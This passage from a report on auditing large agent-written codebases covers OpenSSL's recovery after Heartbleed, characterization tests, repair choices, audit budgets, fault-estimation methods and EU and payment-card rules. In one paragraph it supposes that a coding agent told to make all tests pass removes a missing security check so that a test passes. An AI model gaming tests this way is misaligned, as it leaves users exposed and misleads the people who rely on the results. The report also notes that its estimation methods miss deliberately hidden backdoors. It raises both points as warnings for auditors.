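OpenSSL is a free library that programs use to encrypt internet connections. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a vulnerability that let attackers read passwords and private keys from servers that used OpenSSL. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that the library was badly neglected, with no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations, and almost 1,500 unresolved problem reports.

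The Linux Foundation started a fund that paid for two full-time developers and an audit, and donations paid for two more developers. The team began requiring a second person to review every change, reformatted the code in a single style and split long functions into shorter ones. It also deleted 315 source files in the 25 months after Heartbleed. Many supported obsolete computers or old, insecure ways of encrypting a connection.

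People found 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016, about 30 a year, compared with four a year before Heartbleed. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the increase came mostly from people looking harder at old code. From 2017 to 2019, the rate fell to about seven a year, and the average severity was lower than before Heartbleed. An auditor's client should expect a similar peak in reported vulnerabilities and not assume that the repairs are failing.

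The funded audit contributed little to that total. NCC Group (2015), which had examined TrueCrypt's encryption, carried it out in two phases. OpenSSL (2016) reported that the auditors had found nothing above low severity in any released version, and Walden found only one official vulnerability report that credited the auditors. One reason is that OpenSSL had asked them to examine the development version, where much of the code was new.

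The auditors' design advice may have been more valuable than their findings. OpenSSL built its network messages by writing directly to memory, where a miscalculated length could overwrite other data. The auditors recommended using a small set of functions that check the length every time, and OpenSSL converted all the code that builds messages for encrypted connections to use them. This prevented a whole class of mistakes that could have recurred if OpenSSL had only patched them one at a time. The auditors also warned that breaking up complex functions would make the code safer in the long term but could introduce new bugs in the short term.

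Old faults remained even after this work. Two more audits followed, one reported in 2019 and another, by Trail of Bits, announced by OpenSSL (2024). In January 2026, OpenSSL disclosed twelve more vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE says its AI system found all of them (in Schneier, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, 2026). *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that some had been there since 1998. At least one was much newer, a flaw in checking encrypted key files that affects only version 3.4 and later (OpenSSL, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*), so good development practices had not prevented new faults.

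### LibreSSL and wholesale deletion

In 2014, the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, copied OpenSSL's code to start a separate version, LibreSSL, rather than wait for OpenSSL to recover. They began by deleting large parts of the code. The developer Bob Beck told Threatpost that they had already removed 90,000 lines. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, said in Ars Technica that these included thousands of lines for the old operating system VMS, and that programs written for OpenSSL could still use LibreSSL.

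According to *LibreSSL at BSDCan*, notes on a talk by Beck, OpenSSL's own memory management system, not Heartbleed, finally led to the split. By default, it kept freed memory instead of returning it, which prevented testing tools from detecting misuse. Code that hides misuse from testing tools in this way should be among the first things an auditor's client removes, because every later test depends on its removal. Beck also said that experienced programmers had avoided reading OpenSSL because the code was "too horrible to look at".

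Nobody has to audit or repair deleted code, and an attacker cannot exploit it. But the number of lines deleted is a poor measure of safety, since some of them, such as code for a computer nobody owns, may never have run.

### Recording what the code does before changing it

To change code safely, programmers need a way to notice when they have altered something by accident. If no specification exists, they can write characterization tests, which record what the code does now without judging whether it is right. The programmer Michael Feathers, who developed the method, illustrates it with a badly written function that removes formatting tags from text (Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*). A test of that function could proceed like this:

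1. The programmer calls the function with a chosen input, such as `<b>Sale</b> today`.
2. The test states an expected result that is certainly wrong, such as `?`.
3. The test fails, and the error message shows the actual result, `Saletoday`.
4. The programmer replaces `?` with `Saletoday`, so the test passes.
5. The programmer repeats this with other inputs.

The second step confirms that the test can fail. Some programmers find it easier to write the expected result, see the test pass, and then briefly break the code to see the test fail, as ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) recommends.

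In this example, the function dropped the space between the two words. After the slash in a closing tag, it always moves ahead four characters, which is right for a two-letter tag such as `</em>` but one too many for `</b>`. The test now passes only if the space is missing, so anyone who repairs the function will make the test fail.

Feathers accepts this because the tests are meant to document actual behaviour. Early in his career, he fixed what he had been told was a bug, and users complained because they depended on it. He therefore leaves a suspicious result in the tests until somebody decides whether it is a fault.

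Characterization tests that record faults are riskier when agents do the repairs. Suppose one of the shop's tests records that a customer can open another's invoice. If a developer adds the missing check, the test fails, and an agent told to make all the tests pass may remove the check. The auditor should label every test that records a suspected fault, and whoever repairs the fault should change the test in the same commit.

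### Choosing between the four options

For the online shop, the decisions might look like this:

| Part | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | One missing ownership check | Patch |
| Photo uploads | Many memory errors in a C library that resizes photos | Isolate |
| Second payment package | Nothing in the shop uses it | Delete |
| Refunds | Three sessions wrote three conflicting sets of rules | Regenerate |

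Patching makes sense when the fault is small and the surrounding code is sound. It is the quickest option and leaves the least new code to check. But a codebase can collect many patches without getting easier to understand, and a patch can postpone a problem, as windowing did.

To isolate the photo library, the shop would run it as a separate program that receives a photo and returns a smaller one. The operating system would deny it access to the network, the customer database and all other files. An attacker who took control of it could then corrupt photos but not steal passwords. The shop's other software would have to check each returned photo, for example by rejecting any larger than the requested size. GAO's plan included something similar between systems, where "bridges" and "filters" converted dates in the wrong format before they reached a repaired system.

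Isolation is especially useful when an auditor suspects a backdoor but can't prove it, because the restrictions work whatever the code was meant to do. It doesn't help when the harm comes from the code's output. Moonwell's price setting could have done the same damage from inside an isolated program, because the rest of the software would still have acted on the wrong price.

Before deleting any code, the client should find out whether it is in use. Searching the source code for calls to it can miss some, so it is worth logging what runs too. A month of logs may not be enough. The Senate committee expected some Y2K faults to appear only at the end of a quarter or a year, and a log covering only June would also miss the shop's annual tax report.

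Rewriting software used to be a last resort because it was expensive. Anthropic estimates that moving a million lines to another language once took four years and $3–4 million of engineers' time, and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A common rule of thumb for Y2K was one dollar per line just to find, correct and test the dates. The agents' translation of Bun cost 31 cents per original line, not counting the later audits and repairs.

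When reviewers kept finding the same mistake, Anthropic's developers also added a rule to the agents' instructions and regenerated the affected files instead of patching each one. Mike Krieger ran his entire translation from Python three times, discarding the first two outputs and revising the rules after each. In one month, individual developers at the company moved ten packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

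Anthropic sells the models that did this work. The projects were also all translations, so the old program defined what the new one should do. A company that regenerates faulty code from a specification has no such guide. If the shop's refund policy is ambiguous, a new agent may misread it as the earlier ones did. Someone therefore has to settle the policy before the code is regenerated, and the new version needs its own audit.

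### Do agents' repairs introduce new faults?

Agents' repairs sometimes introduce new faults, but there is far less evidence on how often this happens than on how many faults agents can find. Bun's team, for example, dropped automatic security fixes that would have added new memory faults. People also introduce faults when repairing code. Huawei's repair of critical vulnerabilities introduced a major new problem, and the Senate committee noted that fixing one section of a program often causes faults elsewhere.

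If agents make *n* repairs, a share *q* of them introduces a new fault, and a second review has recall *r*, then the number of new faults left after that review is about

$$n \times q \times (1 - r)$$

If agents make 200 repairs and one in ten introduces a fault, there will be 20 new faults. A review with 72% recall, the rate Claude Code achieved on known vulnerabilities, would find about 14 of them and miss about six. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, but a client can estimate the real rate by having an experienced programmer check a random sample of the repairs.

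The methods from earlier sections can make each repair safer if the client uses them in this order:

1. Before the repair, someone writes a test that fails because of the fault.
2. The agent makes the repair, and the test passes.
3. The characterization tests run again. Only those labelled as recording this fault should fail.
4. The old and repaired versions run on the same inputs, and someone checks that the repair explains every difference.
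5. A reviewer who did not write the repair reads the changed lines and looks for the original mistake in similar code.

The fourth step would probably catch a repair that corrects delivery charges but also changes refunds. It would not catch a new vulnerability that none of the inputs triggers, so the fifth step is still needed.

### How agent-written code differs from old code

Over years of use, users of old software have usually reported the faults they meet every day. The faults that remain tend to appear only with unusual inputs, like the OpenSSL flaws from 1998. Software that agents finished last month may still contain both kinds, so testing its ordinary features should reveal more faults than it would in a system from the 1990s. Old code also sometimes has a living author or maintainer who can explain a strange rule, while agent-written code has no such person.

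New software, however, has few users who rely on its mistakes. The complaint that Feathers received is unlikely in the first weeks, so the client can correct odd behaviour more freely than the owner of an old system. Replacing the code is also cheap, and no team has spent ten years learning how it works. But a regenerated component has no record of use, and faults that customers reported in the old version may return unless somebody has turned those reports into tests.

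Code becomes harder to replace as it ages, because customers adapt to its behaviour and other programs come to depend on it. A client considering regeneration should therefore decide soon after the audit, before patching dozens of faults in code it may throw away.

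## What an audit costs, when to stop and what it may claim

Nearly all the cost of an audit is people's time. AI models can search a million lines for about $10,000 or much less, but people still have to read the most important code, decide which reports are true and check the repairs. A budget therefore starts with an estimate of how fast people can do this work.

### How fast people can read code

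AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a ten-month study at Cisco, ending in 2006, in which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The article concludes that reviewers should cover no more than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that someone who covers more than 1,000 is probably not looking at the code at all. It also advises reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, because concentration fades. The company that sold Cisco its review software did the analysis. Fast reviews may also have found fewer faults simply because some changes were easy to check.

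In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) dealt with part of that problem by controlling for developers' ability and other factors. In two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects, so even careful reading can miss nearly half. These reviewers were checking their own code, so someone new to a codebase will probably do worse at the same speed.

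The median American software developer earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Employers also pay for benefits, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts wages at 68.5% of the total cost of a full-time worker in private industry. With 2,080 paid hours in a year, an hour of a developer's work costs

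$$\frac{\$135{,}980}{2{,}080 \times 0.685} \approx \$95$$

Reading a million lines of code at 200 lines an hour takes 5,000 hours and would cost $475,000. At 500 lines an hour, it would cost $190,000. Someone who can read carefully for four hours a day would need about five years at the slower speed. Few companies will therefore have people read everything.

### A budget for a million lines

The low case below describes a fairly clean codebase and a cautious AI reviewer, and the high case describes a poor codebase and a reviewer that raises many false alarms. In both cases, the company's own staff do the work at $95 an hour.

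**Reading.** In the low case, people read the 50,000 most important lines at 500 an hour. In the high case, they read 300,000 lines at 200 an hour. Those 300,000 lines make up the same share of the codebase as the top four parts do of the online shop.

**Model tokens.** OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a line of code is about ten tokens, reading the codebase five times takes 50 million input tokens. With five million output tokens, the low case comes to $600. The high case uses the largest consumption that *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* recorded for one project, about 225 million input and 38 million output tokens, and assumes three such runs:

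$$3 \times (225 \times \$8 + 38 \times \$40) \approx \$10{,}000$$

**Sorting.** In that study, researchers spent more than 150 hours inspecting 355 reports by hand, or about 25 minutes each. That is close to Xiong and Zhang's 24 minutes, although the 150 hours also included working out why the false reports were wrong. The low case has 200 reports. At Codex's false-report rate on live projects, 20%, 160 of them are real faults. The high case has 5,000 reports. At Claude Code's rate, 79%, 1,050 of them are real faults.

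**Repair.** Agents make the repairs, and a person spends one hour on each repair in the low case and four hours in the high case. These times are guesses because there are no good measurements. A repair that uses a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens adds $10 to the cost.

The budget also includes time to set up the tools, map the codebase and write the report, which is another guess.

| Item | Low case | High case |
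|---|---|---|
| Set-up and report | 80 hours: $7,600 | 400 hours: $38,000 |
| Reading by people | 100 hours: $9,500 | 1,500 hours: $142,500 |
| Model tokens for the search | $600 | $10,000 |
| Sorting | 83 hours: $7,900 | 2,083 hours: $197,900 |
| Repair | 160 × $105 = $16,800 | 1,050 × $390 = $409,500 |
| Total | $42,400 | $797,900 |

The number of reports affects the total cost most, because each one takes time to sort and the real ones also need repairs. With 200 reports instead of 5,000 and everything else unchanged, the high case falls to about $215,000. Cutting the time per repair from four hours to one would save about $300,000, and reading only as much as in the low case would save $133,000. A trial run on a few parts of the codebase gives an early idea of how many reports to expect.

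The budget covers only serious faults. AgileConnection's article suggests that new code typically has at least 50 defects of all kinds per 1,000 lines, which would be at least 50,000 in this codebase. Sorting 50,000 reports would cost about $2 million before any repairs.

Token prices hardly matter at this scale. OpenAI takes 40% off some requests that can wait up to eight hours, which suits an audit but would save at most $4,000 on the search. Access to a suitable model may be a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices as Astra's, but the company automatically sends many cybersecurity queries to less capable models unless the customer has joined its verification programme. OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber also requires approval. It costs two and a half times as much as Astra and would raise the high case by $15,000.

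### Where the money goes

Sorting and repair now cost more than finding. Together they make up 58% of the total in the low case and 76% in the high case, while reading and tokens make up 24% and 19%. The exact shares depend on guessed repair times, and sorting alone costs more than finding only in the high case.

Auditors' own experience supports this. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* says that AI gives the firm useful leads in its audits, but that checking them and understanding their context remain the largest cost. SRLabs, the consultancy that found most AI findings to be false in 2025, sells expert audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Armillotta and colleagues also warn that easily produced reports can move the bottleneck to the people who check them.

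SRLabs suggests acting on a finding only if it comes with an input that reproduces the fault, a failing test, or an argument showing how an outsider could reach the dangerous operation. This would reduce the work of sorting findings, though it would probably also exclude some real faults. The firm also starts its audits by hand and uses AI later, mainly to check for gaps, so that its staff understand the system before they judge any reports about it. That order is sensible for a codebase that two or three people can come to know, but an auditor with a million unread lines needs a model to map the code much earlier.

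Checking code can now cost more than writing it. Agents translated Bun into about a million lines of Rust for about $165,000, and the audit budget above ranges from a quarter of that to almost five times as much. When translating a million lines took $3–4 million of engineers' time, even the high case would have been only about a quarter of the project's cost. Building has become much cheaper, but sorting and reading still take people about as long as before. A company that sets its audit budget as a small percentage of its spending on agents will therefore probably budget too little.

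### What professional audits cost

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits of free software, managed ten audits for Amazon in 2022 and 2023. They cost an average of $74,000 each and together led to fixes for 19 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. An OSTIF presentation gives the same average across its engagements, and $6,592 per bug fix or new testing tool. The second figure probably divides the cost of a whole audit by the number of results, so it isn't the price of a repair.

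According to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), $2.8 million went into the year's work, which included 24 published audits with 231 security findings, 181 of them low-severity or informational. That is about $12,000 per finding. The much lower figure of $16 per vulnerability in the REVELIO experiment covers only computing, while OSTIF's total also pays people to choose the scope, check the findings and help with repairs.

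The extra work seems worthwhile. All 50 of the critical, high and medium findings in 2025 had a fix, as did 80% of the rest. OSTIF reports that auditors in its programme for cloud software made 112 findings in a year, and 97% had a fix. Anthropic's Glasswing scans had led to fixes for about 12% of the vulnerabilities reported. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Glasswing sent far more reports to projects that had not necessarily asked for them, but a short list of findings with fixes is still more useful to a client than a much longer list waiting for them.

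Outside specialists can cost far more than $95 an hour. Trail of Bits quoted $700 an hour in an application for a security role with the blockchain network Arbitrum. At that rate, $74,000 buys 106 hours, and having specialists do the set-up and reading in the high case would add more than $1.1 million. The firm's engagements range from one week to more than 30 engineer-weeks, according to its *Arbitrum Research & Development Collective*. The Arbitrum DAO Procurement Committee, which planned subsidies for audits, estimated that two months' work would cost $200,000 on average.

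Prices depend more on what the code does than on its length. For smart contracts, small programs that control money on a blockchain, the Security Alliance roughly estimates five weeks or more for anything above 4,000 lines, at $1,000 to $60,000 a week. At 4,000 lines every five weeks, a million lines would take 24 years. Professional audits of large codebases avoid this by covering only part of the code. Quarkslab's 2025 audit of Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, took 100 person-days and covered only selected components because the codebase was too large for the time available.

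### Judging whether the search is complete

The simplest evidence of completeness is a coverage report. For every file, it should list the methods used to examine it, whether each one finished, and how long people spent reading. Reading times are worth including because NASA warns that an inspection done with very little effort is very unlikely to have found most of the defects. If a reviewer got through the shop's 9,000 lines of login code in three hours, the auditor should treat those lines as unread.

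Coverage doesn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed. One way to estimate this is to plant known faults in a separate copy of the codebase and count how many the reviewers find, a method that dates from the early 1970s. Suppose the auditor plants 20 faults, and reviewers who don't know where they are find 15 of them along with 45 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the total number of real faults is about

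$$45 \times \frac{20}{15} = 60$$

About 15 would then remain. In practice, the auditor may plant faults that are too easy, and the estimate will then be too low.

Capture-recapture needs no planted faults. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. For software, two reviewers examine the same code separately. If they find *a* and *b* faults, and *m* of these are the same, then

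$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in the shop's payment code, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so presumably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. This estimate is imprecise when the numbers are small. If only eight faults were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 38, and about 11 would remain.

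The client can use such an estimate to decide whether to continue. If another round costs $20,000 and is likely to find half of the five remaining faults, each fault found will cost about $8,000. That may be cheap for payment code but too expensive for product pages.

But the method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are about equally easy to find. Armillotta and colleagues' results make it possible to check the estimate against a known total. Antaeus found 20 of the 35 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4, and 12 of these were the same. An auditor who didn't know the true number would have estimated

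$$\frac{20 \times 14}{12} \approx 23$$

The two models had found 22 faults between them and missed 13. They tended to miss the same faults, so the auditor would have concluded that about one remained. A person and a model might overlap less in what they miss, but the estimate is still best treated as a minimum.

The estimate fails for code meant to escape notice. If the payment code also contained one backdoor, or a thousand, that neither reviewer could recognise, the lists would still have 20 and 15 faults with ten in common, and the estimate would still be 30. Planting faults has a similar weakness, because finding 15 of 20 ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that reviewers would find a fault someone worked hard to hide.

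The auditor therefore can't rely on a single number to decide when to stop. A reasonable rule is to stop when every high-priority part has had the planned checks, the reviewers have found most of the planted faults, and a further round turns up few new serious faults. If any of these conditions isn't met when the money runs out, the auditor should say so in the report.

### What the report may claim

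The Security Alliance warns that an audit does not guarantee bug-free code and assesses it only at one point in time. A report should therefore identify the exact commit, as Bun's audit of unsafe blocks did. The cover of the sample report in Trail of Bits' *Every part of the report does a job* also lists the dates, the number of engineers, the amount of work and the method. In that fictional audit, four engineers spent a total of ten person-weeks and produced 12 findings.

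Readers often miss such details. The Block's *Bitcoin Core's first public third-party audit finds no major vulnerabilities* reports that Quarkslab's engineers focused on the network code and some adjacent components. The article also mentions Bitcoin Core's wallet and graphical interface, but doesn't list them among the parts examined. Someone who reads only the headline would probably assume the audit covered everything.

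The first page of a report should therefore contain conclusions that are still accurate when someone quotes them alone. For the online shop, they might look like this:

| Too broad | What the evidence might support |
|---|---|
| The shop is secure. | We examined the commit of 2 March and found 14 serious vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have tested repairs. |
| Experts reviewed the code. | People read 25,600 of the 85,800 lines, and an AI model examined the rest. |
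| The shop contains no backdoors. | Eight hours of fuzzing the login server revealed no backdoor. This method can miss backdoors, and we did not test the other parts for them. |
| AI review found 75% of all faults. | The AI reviewer found 15 of the 20 faults we planted. |
| The refund code is proven correct. | We proved that refunds never exceed payments, under the assumptions listed in the appendix. |

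The report should also name the AI models and give the number of runs. It should list the parts that nobody examined and the findings that the client declined to repair. It should also disclose if the auditor sells repairs or if the company that built the coding agent paid for the audit.

### Rules that may require an audit

The three sets of rules below can make a retrospective audit hard to avoid for a company that has released software nobody has read, though none of them explicitly requires one. They make no exception for code written by an agent.

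The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it, with a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must assess the security risks of their products and release them "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". They must also carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security and draw up a software bill of materials. Manufacturers that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

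The duty to test and review makes it harder for a company to take advantage of the word "known" by not looking for vulnerabilities. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but some important types, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. Products released before December 2027 are exempt from most of the requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, which a team of agents could easily do within weeks. The Act probably wouldn't cover the online shop's website, but it probably would cover a phone app for the shop's customers and the server software the app depends on.

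The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. It makes clear that software is a product. If a defect injures someone, damages their property or destroys personal data, the manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those at Moonwell, or free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

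Stanford Law School's essay asks whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller would be liable when unreviewed code fails, and notes that AI-built products carry much the same "as is" disclaimers as software did decades ago. A person in the EU can claim against the manufacturer for injuries and damage covered by the directive, despite any disclaimer. The directive doesn't require an audit, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Audit reports and session logs could help a company defend itself, but they could also show that it knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

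Payment-card companies impose their rules through contracts. Version 4.0.1 of their security standard, PCI DSS, requires bespoke and custom software to be reviewed for vulnerabilities before release. The review can be manual or automated. If it is manual, the reviewers must know about code review and secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the result before release. Since 31 March 2025, the standard has also required an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it.

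A business whose agents wrote and released its payment code without any review would not meet this standard. An AI reviewer might count as an automated review, but the business would have to convince its assessor. Evidence such as the share of planted faults the reviewer found would help. A later audit can find the vulnerabilities the review should have caught and give the business a sound starting point for reviewing its next release, but the code would still have been released without the required review.
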